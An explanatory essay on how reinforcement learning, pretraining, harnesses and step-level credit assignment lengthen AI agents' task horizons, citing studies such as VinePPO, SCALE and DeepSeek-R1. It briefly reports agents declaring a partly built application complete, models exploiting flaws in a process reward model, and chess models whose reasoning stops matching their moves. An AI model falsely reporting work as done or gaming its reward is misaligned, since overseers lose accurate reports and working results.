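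The chess models saw only chess in pretraining, so every additional token was relevant to the puzzles. Together, the two studies suggest that RL works better on a model that has seen a lot of material related to the task, and that larger models don't necessarily gain more from RL. If the same is true of long tasks, pretraining on the histories of software projects and other records of unfinished work may help more than pretraining on the same amount of general text.

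Simply making more attempts per problem was less useful. The blog post compares training with 5 and 64 attempts per question, including on questions that the base model rarely answered correctly. Final scores were usually similar. With 64 attempts, the model needed fewer questions to improve, but with 5 it needed less compute early in training.

### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them more frequent

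If RL can only bring out what a base model already does occasionally, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Yue and colleagues argued for a view like this in 2025, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the evidence, RL raises pass@1 but doesn't improve pass@k when *k* is large enough.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems in a test, and a 2% chance of solving each of the others. It succeeds in 11% of single attempts, but given 128 tries per problem, it solves about 96% of the problems. Now suppose RL raises the chance on the easier half to 60% and reduces the chance on the harder half to zero. Success on single attempts rises to 30%, which makes the model more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the share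 of problems it solves within 128 tries falls to 50%.

Bansal and colleagues found that this effect depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came before RL on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell when they applied RL after fine-tuning, but both rose when they applied it directly to the base model. In the blog post, they suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so it had little left to discover through RL. Their results are good evidence that RL doesn't always narrow what a model can do.

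However, 32 tries are too few to establish that an ability is new. A solution that a base model finds once in 1,000 attempts would appear in only about 3% of sets of 32, so if RL made it common, it could look like a new ability. The chess study has a similar limitation. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, and on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. The change on hard puzzles is more than a small adjustment to the model's preferences, but the model might have found those moves without RL, given enough tries. The curriculum experiment by Motwani and colleagues is stronger evidence of new abilities, because the trained model kept its lead on longer chains even when each model had up to 128 tries.

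An agent can become much better at long tasks without gaining a new ability in this sense. It usually gets one attempt at a week's work, so if it makes a necessary decision correctly only once in 50 tries, it will nearly always fail. RL that teaches it to make that decision correctly most of the time could greatly extend its horizon. But if Yue and colleagues are right, these gains eventually run out, and developers then need a better base model or new training data to go further.

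### Learning from records of long tasks

Developers can use mid-training and fine-tuning to train a model on the trajectories of agents that succeeded at long tasks, before the model can do such tasks itself. They don't have to wait for a new attempt to finish, and the model can learn even from tasks it would have failed on every attempt.

Bansal and colleagues compared imitation with RL on mathematics problems, which are much shorter than an agent's typical task. When the model had one written solution per problem, RL beat fine-tuning on single attempts. When it had about 23, fine-tuning alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and fine-tuning followed by RL was best on single attempts. The model seems to have learned more ways to approach a problem from the varied solutions than from its own attempts.

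Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. The researchers largely avoided this trade-off by averaging two updates at each training step, one from the written solution and one from RL. Among the methods with one written solution per problem, the combined method gave the highest pass@32 at every stage of pretraining and preserved the model's general abilities.

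The form of the training examples matters too. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned language models on different kinds of chess data and then trained them with RL. Training a model to name the best move immediately led to the strongest play, but after RL its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, more stable RL and reasoning that matched the chosen move. An agent on a long task often has to rely on plans it wrote hours earlier, so a mismatch between its reasoning and its actions could do more harm than in a chess puzzle.

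Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found they could predict performance after RL from measurements taken before it, including the quality of a model's reasoning and how often it made false statements about the game. A developer could use these measurements to choose between sets of examples without doing a full RL run on each.

None of these studies trained a model on records of work that takes people days. Imitation can also fail. Qu and colleagues found that training on complete solutions lowered their model's score on new competition problems. A written solution may skip steps the model needs, or use methods it can't yet carry out reliably. Agent records are more complete because they include the failed commands and the repairs, but a model may learn to repeat the mistakes.

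Good records of people doing long tasks are scarce, so an obvious alternative is to train on records from a stronger agent, which has usually been through RL itself. Epoch AI describes the general practice, called distillation, in which a developer has a leading model write out good reasoning and trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. Heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, and may be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Distillation can reduce how much RL each new model needs, but much of what the model learns still comes from earlier RL. Distillation also can't explain how the first agent learned to complete tasks of a given length, unless an earlier agent sometimes completed them when given many attempts or a better harness.

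### Better software around the same model

A harness can help an agent work on longer tasks without changing the model. This matters most when a task outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The harness must then start a new session or replace older text with a summary. The model loses whatever the summary omits unless the harness has saved it elsewhere.

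In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness for building a web application over many sessions. In the first session, the model expands the user's request into a long list of features, all marked as not yet working. It also creates a file for progress notes and writes a script that starts the application. In each later session, the model first reads the notes and the history of saved changes, then checks that the application still runs. It chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tries it in a browser as a user would. If the feature works, the model marks it as done, saves the code and updates the notes.

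Anthropic designed this procedure in response to two problems. Some agents tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Others found a partly built application and declared the project complete. The list shows a new agent what remains, and the saved versions let it undo a bad change without discarding earlier work. Like the regular checks in the 690-step example, the tests catch an error before much more work depends on it.

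Notes and summaries can introduce errors. Suppose each handover between sessions has a 2% chance of losing an essential fact. Even if nothing else goes wrong, only about half of projects would get through 34 handovers. With a 1% chance, about half would get through 69. A fact may also stay in the notes after it stops being true, for example if a later session replaces a database but leaves the old instructions in place. A test that runs the application can reveal such a problem, whereas a summary of the old notes would repeat it.

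Anthropic's account describes how the harness works but includes no measurement of how much it lengthens the horizon. When METR switched between two general harnesses, one model's horizon changed by about a third, which gives some idea of the size of such effects. A harness built for one kind of project could make a larger difference, especially on work that no model can finish in a single session.

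How long an agent keeps running is a poor substitute for such a measurement. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and build a complete workplace chat application similar to Slack. Those hours are the model's running time, whereas a horizon measures human working time. An agent might spend many of its hours on repairs that a person would never need to make.

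A better harness also doesn't remove the influence of earlier RL. A model has to write useful notes, read the right files and respond sensibly to a failed test, and it may have learned these habits through RL. Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, had not accelerated. Models there get only five chances to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress did not accelerate because recent RL has not focused on this setting. If that is right, some of the recent progress depends on giving models the kind of tools they trained with.

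### How much of the growth came from RL

Horizons seem to have grown slowly just before developers began to use much more RL. The participant who gave the GPT-4.5 figure described a plateau between GPT-4, with a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, with 9 minutes in May 2024. At that rate, horizons would double about every 16 or 17 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original trend. Another participant suggested that growth later sped up because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute. If so, and if that catch-up ended soon, horizons would end up less than a year ahead of the older trend.

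Two models are too few to establish a plateau, and METR's margin of error for GPT-4 alone spans a factor of four. GPT-4o was also faster and cheaper than GPT-4, so OpenAI may have used some of its progress to cut costs instead of increasing capability. One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thinks the arrival of RL methods such as GRPO in 2024 best explains the change, but also wonders whether companies had begun to clean their training data more carefully. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, greater spending on running the models and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Timing alone therefore can't separate their effects.

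In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the gains from longer reasoning from the gains at equal length. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason, with the previous version of Claude Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He then measured the gap between that line and the older model's score at the number of tokens the older model used. He counted this gap as the improvement at equal length and attributed the rest to longer reasoning.

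| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much as the older one. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of RL has come from spending more compute each time somebody uses the model. This is a useful way to track where compute is spent, but it doesn't show that RL caused only the smaller gain. RL taught the model to use long reasoning productively, and the older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. The tests also consist of short exam questions, so the shares of the gain could be quite different for tasks that take a person a day.

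Epoch AI agrees that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs. It adds that RL has let models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't complete before with any amount of reasoning. Such tasks often need more steps, so outputs are longer partly because the tasks are harder.

Epoch AI mainly disagrees with another estimate by Ord, which he based on a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more compute for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since RL gave roughly half the improvement, Ord estimated that it would take 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning compute. Epoch AI objects that the chart has only a few points and no numbers on its compute axes. It also cites a much smaller-scale study in which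 a better RL method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute.

Better training methods can therefore lengthen horizons without more RL compute, even if RL still produces the improvement. They can also shorten the reasoning needed for a given result. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, and that by December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match it. Although GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell to about a third in eight months.

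Another way to exclude the effect of longer reasoning is to stop the model from writing any. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test on 37 benchmarks in which the researchers told Astra to answer immediately ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer). Most of the benchmarks required a single-token answer. The researchers estimate that Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, but its margin of error ran from under a minute to about an hour.

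The benchmarks were too easy to measure Astra's horizon precisely. It answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten of them, and the researchers had few tasks long enough to show where it would fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered lowered it to about 9 minutes.

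The improvement on individual tests is easier to trust than the horizon. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scores without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles. Longer written reasoning can't explain those gains. They may come from a better base model, but Astra had also been through RL, which changes the same parameters. A model that has practised a method in writing may later be able to use it without writing it down, so these scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

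It does suggest how much current agents depend on written reasoning and tools. Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is roughly 100 times its horizon without them. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the true ratio could be very different, but even the researchers' highest estimate for the horizon without them is a small fraction of a week.

METR investigated Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in total training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but that growth had not sped up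 in a way that explained the faster progress.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research and development. We can't tell from this estimate what the research improved. Researchers with better AI assistants could have produced better pretraining data, more useful RL tasks or more efficient RL methods. Anthropic could also have given RL a larger share of its compute while its total compute grew at the old rate.

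METR saw data that might distinguish these possibilities. According to thezvi, who quotes the report, the data included measures of pretraining and RL efficiency, and of training compute in many areas. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company withheld the specifics of what is driving the acceleration, partly to avoid giving others a plan for moving faster.

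Ord has suggested that model size explains some of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Allowing for the jump reduces the measured acceleration from 1.9 times to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Ord's explanation could still fit METR's finding on compute if Anthropic put an unusually large share of its resources into one run without increasing the total any faster.

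RL therefore doesn't have to grow in step with the length of tasks. The chess study comes closest to showing this, because it compared models with the same amount of RL but different amounts of pretraining. However, its models were small and its tasks were short. At the largest companies, base models, training records, harnesses and RL have all changed together, and none of the evidence here comes from a frontier model whose horizon grew while its developer held RL fixed.

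## Learning to score steps from final outcomes

Developers could also get more out of the RL they already do by scoring each step separately. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so step scores could teach a model sooner which of its decisions mattered. But on most long tasks nobody can check a single step directly, so the step scores have to come from the final result, which a program can check.

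### The value of an unfinished attempt

Let *h* be the history of an attempt so far, meaning the task and everything the model has written, done and observed. The value of that history is the chance that the attempt will succeed from there:

V(h) = P(success | h)

This chance depends on which model continues the work. In RL, that is usually the model in training.

To score an action *a*, let Q(h, a) be the chance of success if the model takes that action and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is

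A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

V(h) is the average of Q(h, a) over all the actions the model might take, weighted by how often it takes them. A positive advantage therefore means that the action is better than the model's usual choice. If the environment adds no chance of its own, the action always leads to the same new history, h′. Q(h, a) then equals V(h′), and the advantage is simply the change in value:

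A(h, a) = V(h′) − V(h)

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) uses this form for mathematics problems, where each action only adds to the existing text.

When the attempt ends, V is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The step scores therefore add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start. If an attempt starts with a 60% chance of success and fails, its step scores add up to −0.6, but a step that raised the chance of success still gets a positive score. On a set of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so a few steps received most of the credit.

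### Replaying the rest of the attempt

One way to estimate V is to stop at some point in an attempt, have the model finish it many times from there, and calculate the fraction that succeed. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from just after it. The estimate of V falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step scores −0.5.

These estimates are noisy. The standard error of the first one is

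√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

The second estimate has the same error, which makes the error of the difference about 0.22. A score of −0.5 is large enough to detect despite that error, but a change of 0.05 isn't. Even with 150 continuations from each point, the error of the difference would be about 0.05.

Replaying also takes a lot of computation. In a 50-step attempt, the point after one step is also the point before the next, so the model has to generate eight continuations from each of 50 points, or 400 in all. Continuations from later points are shorter, but if each one ends at step 50, they still total about 10,000 steps, roughly 200 times as many as in the original attempt. A group of 64 attempts would require 25,600 continuations.

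### Training a critic

Training a second network, called a critic, to predict V from the history takes less compute. Developers often start with a copy of the language model and modify it to output a single number. After each attempt, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction at every point and the final result.

The critic learns probabilities even though every result is 0 or 1, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the share of similar attempts that succeeded. If 3 of 10 succeeded, a prediction of 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.30 for a prediction of 0.

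Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL method that GRPO simplifies, uses a critic in this way. The critic can learn from every attempt and needs no continuations. Errors in replayed estimates tend to cancel out over many steps, but a critic can make the same mistake every time.

### From human labels to changes in the chance of success

In early work on scoring steps, people judged whether each step was correct. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-4 to write solutions to mathematics problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the training used their labels only up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

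They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these chances. A solution with ten steps at 99% each scores 0.90, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.09. When they picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from the MATH dataset.

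Lightman and colleagues also tested the method on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same solutions and used their best process reward model, instead of people, to label the steps. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

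These results show that step scores are good for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also note that in 2022 Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of supervision on primary-school mathematics.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) instead labeled each step by having a model continue from it repeatedly. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a step counts as reliable if the model often reaches the right answer from there. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its labels correlated strongly with human ones. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), another method, OmegaPRM, used tree search to produce such labels on a larger scale.

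Labels made this way contain mistakes, because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used continuations to label the reasoning steps of a model that writes software tests. When the researchers checked 450 step labels by hand, they corrected 46, about 10%. A process reward model trained on such labels agreed with the corrected labels 77% of the time.

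Even a perfect label for correctness doesn't measure progress, because a correct step, such as restating the problem, may bring the model no closer to an answer. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) therefore proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success, which is the advantage defined above, and measuring it with a different model, called the prover, instead of the one being trained. Compared with using a model that scores only final results, using these scores to guide a search for solutions raised accuracy by more than 8% and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

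A weak prover can help improve a stronger model, perhaps because its chance of success changes more at important steps. In a hypothetical case, a very strong prover might solve a problem 99% of the time from any point, so no step would change its chance much. A weaker one might succeed 10% of the time before the key idea appears and 60% of the time afterwards, which makes the important step easy to find.

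### Why many developers went back to outcome rewards

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critics in PPO could tell good steps from bad ones. They trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They ran 256 continuations from each point to get accurate values to compare with the critic's. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, the critic for the 7-billion-parameter model did little better than picking at random.

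The usual measure of a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which is high, but a critic can score that well by learning only which problems are easy. Suppose half the problems have a 95% chance of success and half have a 5% chance. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 throughout each attempt has an explained variance of 0.81, yet it gives every step before the end a score of zero.

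The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had partly memorised the early steps, which are similar across attempts, and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones.

They then replaced the critic with nine continuations from each point and left the rest of PPO unchanged. Each round of training took up to five times as long for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one, but the models learned more from each round. On the same hardware, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the larger one in two-thirds of the time. Better step scores can therefore save more time than they take to compute, at least when the solutions are short and an attempt can restart from any point.

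DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, reached a more discouraging conclusion about process reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- The model in training learns to exploit flaws in the process reward model. Retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the rest of the training.

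DeepSeek also tried tree search guided by a critic, as in AlphaGo. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and when the researchers limited how many the search could explore, it sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a critic accurate enough to keep improving the model.

Outcome rewards also worked well without step scores. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training with only a program that checked its answers and their format. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert says other developers quickly adopted similar recipes, but he still lists assigning credit to steps in long tasks as an open research problem.

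DeepSeek gives no measurements for its failed attempts and cautions that they don't show the methods can't work. It also found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale RL their benefit didn't justify the extra computation. The objection that a model can exploit its scorer's flaws applies to any trained scorer. It applies much less to replayed continuations, because a program checks the result of each one.

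### Why agent tasks are harder

Agent tasks mostly avoid DeepSeek's first problem, because each command and its output form a natural step, but the second problem gets worse. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's action, unlike a line of mathematics, is often not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to judge it by what eventually happens.

*PRO-Step* (2026) shows that such judgements can be much less reliable for some types of step than for others. The researchers used one model to label the steps of a search agent and stronger models to audit the labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the reasoning had added anything useful.

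Replaying is also harder with agents. A researcher can return to an earlier point in a mathematics solution by giving the model the same text again. An agent may have changed files, databases and websites, and the researcher has to restore all of them to their earlier state. A developer can save copies of a simulated computer, but can't take back an email the agent has sent to a real customer. Continuations also take longer when the agent has to run tests or wait for downloads. If each step in the 50-step example takes a minute, the 400 continuations take about 170 hours of machine time.

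An agent also sees only part of its environment. Two attempts can have identical histories even though a server has failed unnoticed in one of them. V(h) averages over such hidden differences. When the agent discovers the failure, V(h) falls, even if checking was the right step.

A single change in V therefore reflects both the quality of an action and what the agent learns about the environment. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and runs a test that it was always going to run. The test has a 40% chance of passing, which would raise V to 0.9, and a 60% chance of failing, which would lower V to 0.4. The average V after the test is still 0.6, so the advantage of running it is zero. In any one attempt, however, V changes by either +0.3 or −0.2, so only the average over many attempts gives the right score.

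Agents can also undo their own progress, and a scorer trained only on smooth, successful attempts may not learn to recognise this. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit rules for scoring such setbacks in robotics. An action that moves the task forward earns full credit, and a failed attempt to grasp an object temporarily earns half. If the robot later destroys what it achieved, it loses the credit, but it can earn new credit by repairing the damage.

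In a simplified example, placing each of four blocks counts for a quarter of a task. A robot that has placed two blocks is at 50%. If it knocks one off, its progress falls to 25%, then returns to 50% when it puts the block back. To apply the rules, Xu and colleagues used a video-understanding model to mark the actions in each recording. People corrected the timing, and a program calculated the percentages. The researchers trained a model called NimCritic on more than 800 hours of video and tested it on 300 recordings that included hesitation, setbacks and recovery.

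On an older benchmark, NimCritic scored 0.82 for judging whether the robot had succeeded by the end, about 65% higher than the frame-shuffling method of Ma and colleagues, even when that method used a much newer model, GPT-6-Sol. Like the milestones in the World Potential Model, NimCritic's percentages measure what the robot has achieved, not its chance of success, so a robot that placed three blocks and then broke its gripper would still be at 75%.

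### A critic trained to predict success

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) checked whether PPO's critics have the same weakness on agent tasks as on mathematics. They stopped agents partway through tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop. At each point, they sampled several possible next actions and replayed the rest of the task several times after each one. They compared the actions in pairs and measured how often the critic gave the higher score to the action with the better results. The critic was less accurate when more steps remained, and its accuracy was close to chance in the third of cases furthest from the end.

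Their method, SCALE, keeps this critic but adds a second output. The first output predicts the return, which is the total reward the agent will collect, with later rewards usually counting for less. The second predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task.

Predictions of expected return and of the chance of success can favour different actions when the environment gives partial credit. Suppose one product in a web shop always earns a score of 0.8 because it lacks a feature the customer asked for. Another has a 50% chance of scoring 1, a complete success, and a 50% chance of scoring 0.4. The first has the higher expected return, 0.8 compared with 0.7, but no chance of complete success. If the only reward is 1 or 0 at the end and rewards are not discounted over time, the two predictions should be the same.

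Training fits the first output to the returns and the second to whether each attempt succeeded. SCALE then calculates the change in the predicted chance of success after each action:

δ_t = p_(t+1) − p_t

Here p_t is the prediction before action *t*. For the last action, SCALE uses the actual result, 1 or 0, in place of p_(t+1). An action can also have effects that show only later, so its success credit includes later changes, with less weight on those further away:

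A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 before three actions, and the attempt then succeeds. The changes are −0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. If λ is 0, the first action gets a score of −0.2, which depends entirely on the critic's predictions. If λ is 1, it gets +0.5, the final result minus the first prediction. If λ is 0.9, it gets about +0.39. A higher λ makes the score depend less on the critic but more on luck later in the attempt.

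SCALE multiplies this credit by a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable the success predictions are, then adds the result to the ordinary advantage that PPO calculates from the return. The weight is the product of two parts. The first comes from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the results. If half the attempts succeed, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A critic with a score of 0.15 removes 40% of that error, so the first part is 0.4. The second part is explained variance, which is also 0.4 in this example if the predictions are right on average, giving a weight of 0.16. A critic that does no better than a constant guess gets a weight of zero.

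Liu and colleagues tested SCALE on five benchmarks with three Qwen models. Besides ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, they used BFCL-v4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and AppWorld, where the model carries out requests in simulated apps. The table shows success rates in per cent, except for AppWorld, where it shows the average share of checks passed.

| Model | Benchmark | PPO | Best other RL method | SCALE |
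|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ScienceWorld | 10.9 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 51.5 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.4 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 24.0 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 68.7 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL-v4 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AppWorld | 27.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
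| Qwen3-8B | BFCL-v4 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AppWorld | 26.7 | 50.4 | 49.1 |

SCALE beat PPO by 9.5 to 42.5 points, but it beat the best other method by only 0.5 to 4.5 points and lost to it once, on AppWorld. The results for the first three benchmarks are averages of three runs, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The ScienceWorld figures also overstate success, because an attempt that runs out of steps counts as a success if it has earned any points. The comparison leaves out replayed continuations, the method SCALE's critic would replace, so it doesn't show whether the critic is as good.

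The researchers also removed or changed parts of SCALE one at a time, using Qwen3-8B.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |
| No reliability weight | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| No success credit | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| No success prediction | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| Only the immediate change in predicted success (λ = 0) | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| No return prediction | 29.8 | 20.2 |
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |
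| Before training | 31.3 | 13.6 |

Using only the immediate change gave worse results than using no success credit. A critic's estimate of a single step can therefore make results worse, which is consistent with the VinePPO results. The success predictions also can't replace the return. When trained without it, the model did worse on BFCL-v4 than before training.

The success predictions don't account for all of SCALE's lead over PPO. Even without them, SCALE scored 7 points higher than PPO on BFCL-v4 and 13 points higher on AppWorld, although the two methods should then be much alike. Liu and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap. One possible reason is that SCALE calculates one score for each complete action and gives it to all the tokens in that action, whereas standard PPO estimates a value at every token.

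The reliability weight can also mislead, because the Brier score and explained variance measure predictions across all attempts. A critic can do well on both just by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't rank the actions available at one point. Liu and colleagues prove that the success credit ranks two actions correctly on average if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the critic's largest error. With errors of up to 0.1, this guarantee applies only when the chances differ by more than 0.2, and most steps in the mathematics experiments changed the chance of success by much less.

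SCALE's critic had a higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks, and its training was generally more stable. But Liu and colleagues don't report how it did on the ranking test that PPO's critic failed. The attempts were also short: trained agents took about 19 steps on average in ALFWorld, 13 in ScienceWorld and 7 in WebShop, and the function-calling and app tasks allowed at most 10. The scores from PPO's critic were already close to guesses at the start of attempts like these, and an agent that works for days may take thousands of steps.

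## Scoring progress without training a separate scorer

Developers can score individual steps without training a critic by using something they may already have: a copy of the model from before RL, a list of milestones, one good solution to each task, or a general-purpose model that can check written criteria. Each method has its own ways of going wrong.

### Comparing a model before and after RL

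Because RL makes rewarded actions more likely, the change in an action's probability should indicate how useful the action was.

In one common kind of RL, this change gives the advantage exactly, at least in theory. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RL, called the reference policy, and penalises the model for moving away from it. Let π(a|h) be the probability that the model takes action *a* after history *h*, and π_ref(a|h) the same probability for the reference policy. Training then maximises the average total of

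reward − β log(π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h))

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so researchers call this KL-regularised RL.

To find the best policy, take one history at a time. Let Q(h, a) be the expected total after action *a*, including later rewards and later penalties. The best probabilities maximise

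Σ π(a|h) × [Q(h, a) − β log(π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h))]

where the sum runs over all possible actions. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. At the maximum, no such exchange helps, and calculus shows that the expression in square brackets then has the same value for every action. This value is also the average, so it equals V(h), the value of the history with the penalty included. Writing A(h, a) for Q(h, a) − V(h) gives

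A(h, a) = β log(π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h))

or, rearranged,

π(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) × exp(A(h, a) / β)

Suppose an agent can run the tests before it edits a file, which leads to success 80% of the time, or edit straight away, which leads to success 40% of the time. The reference policy does each half the time, β is 0.2, and nothing the agent does later affects the outcome. The best policy then runs the tests 88% of the time. From the two policies' probabilities alone, the formula gives a score of 0.2 × ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.11 for running the tests and 0.2 × ln(0.12/0.5) = −0.29 for editing straight away. The scores differ by 0.40, which is also the difference between the two chances of success.

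*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this score the progress advantage. Earlier work had used the same ratio to recover the reward, but that works only when the model's own text determines everything that happens next. An agent also receives tool outputs and replies from users, which it can't fully predict. The paper proves that the formula for the advantage still holds for agents, because Q and V already average over what the environment might do.

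To score an attempt, the method runs two copies of the model, the trained one and a reference, over the attempt's full record and notes the probability each gives to every token the agent wrote. It subtracts the reference model's log probability from the trained model's for each token, then combines the differences into a score for each step or for the whole attempt. Subtracting helps keep correct text from scoring badly just because it is rare. In one airline task, the trained model gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, probably because such strings are less common than ordinary sentences. The reference model gave them even lower probabilities, so the difference was positive.

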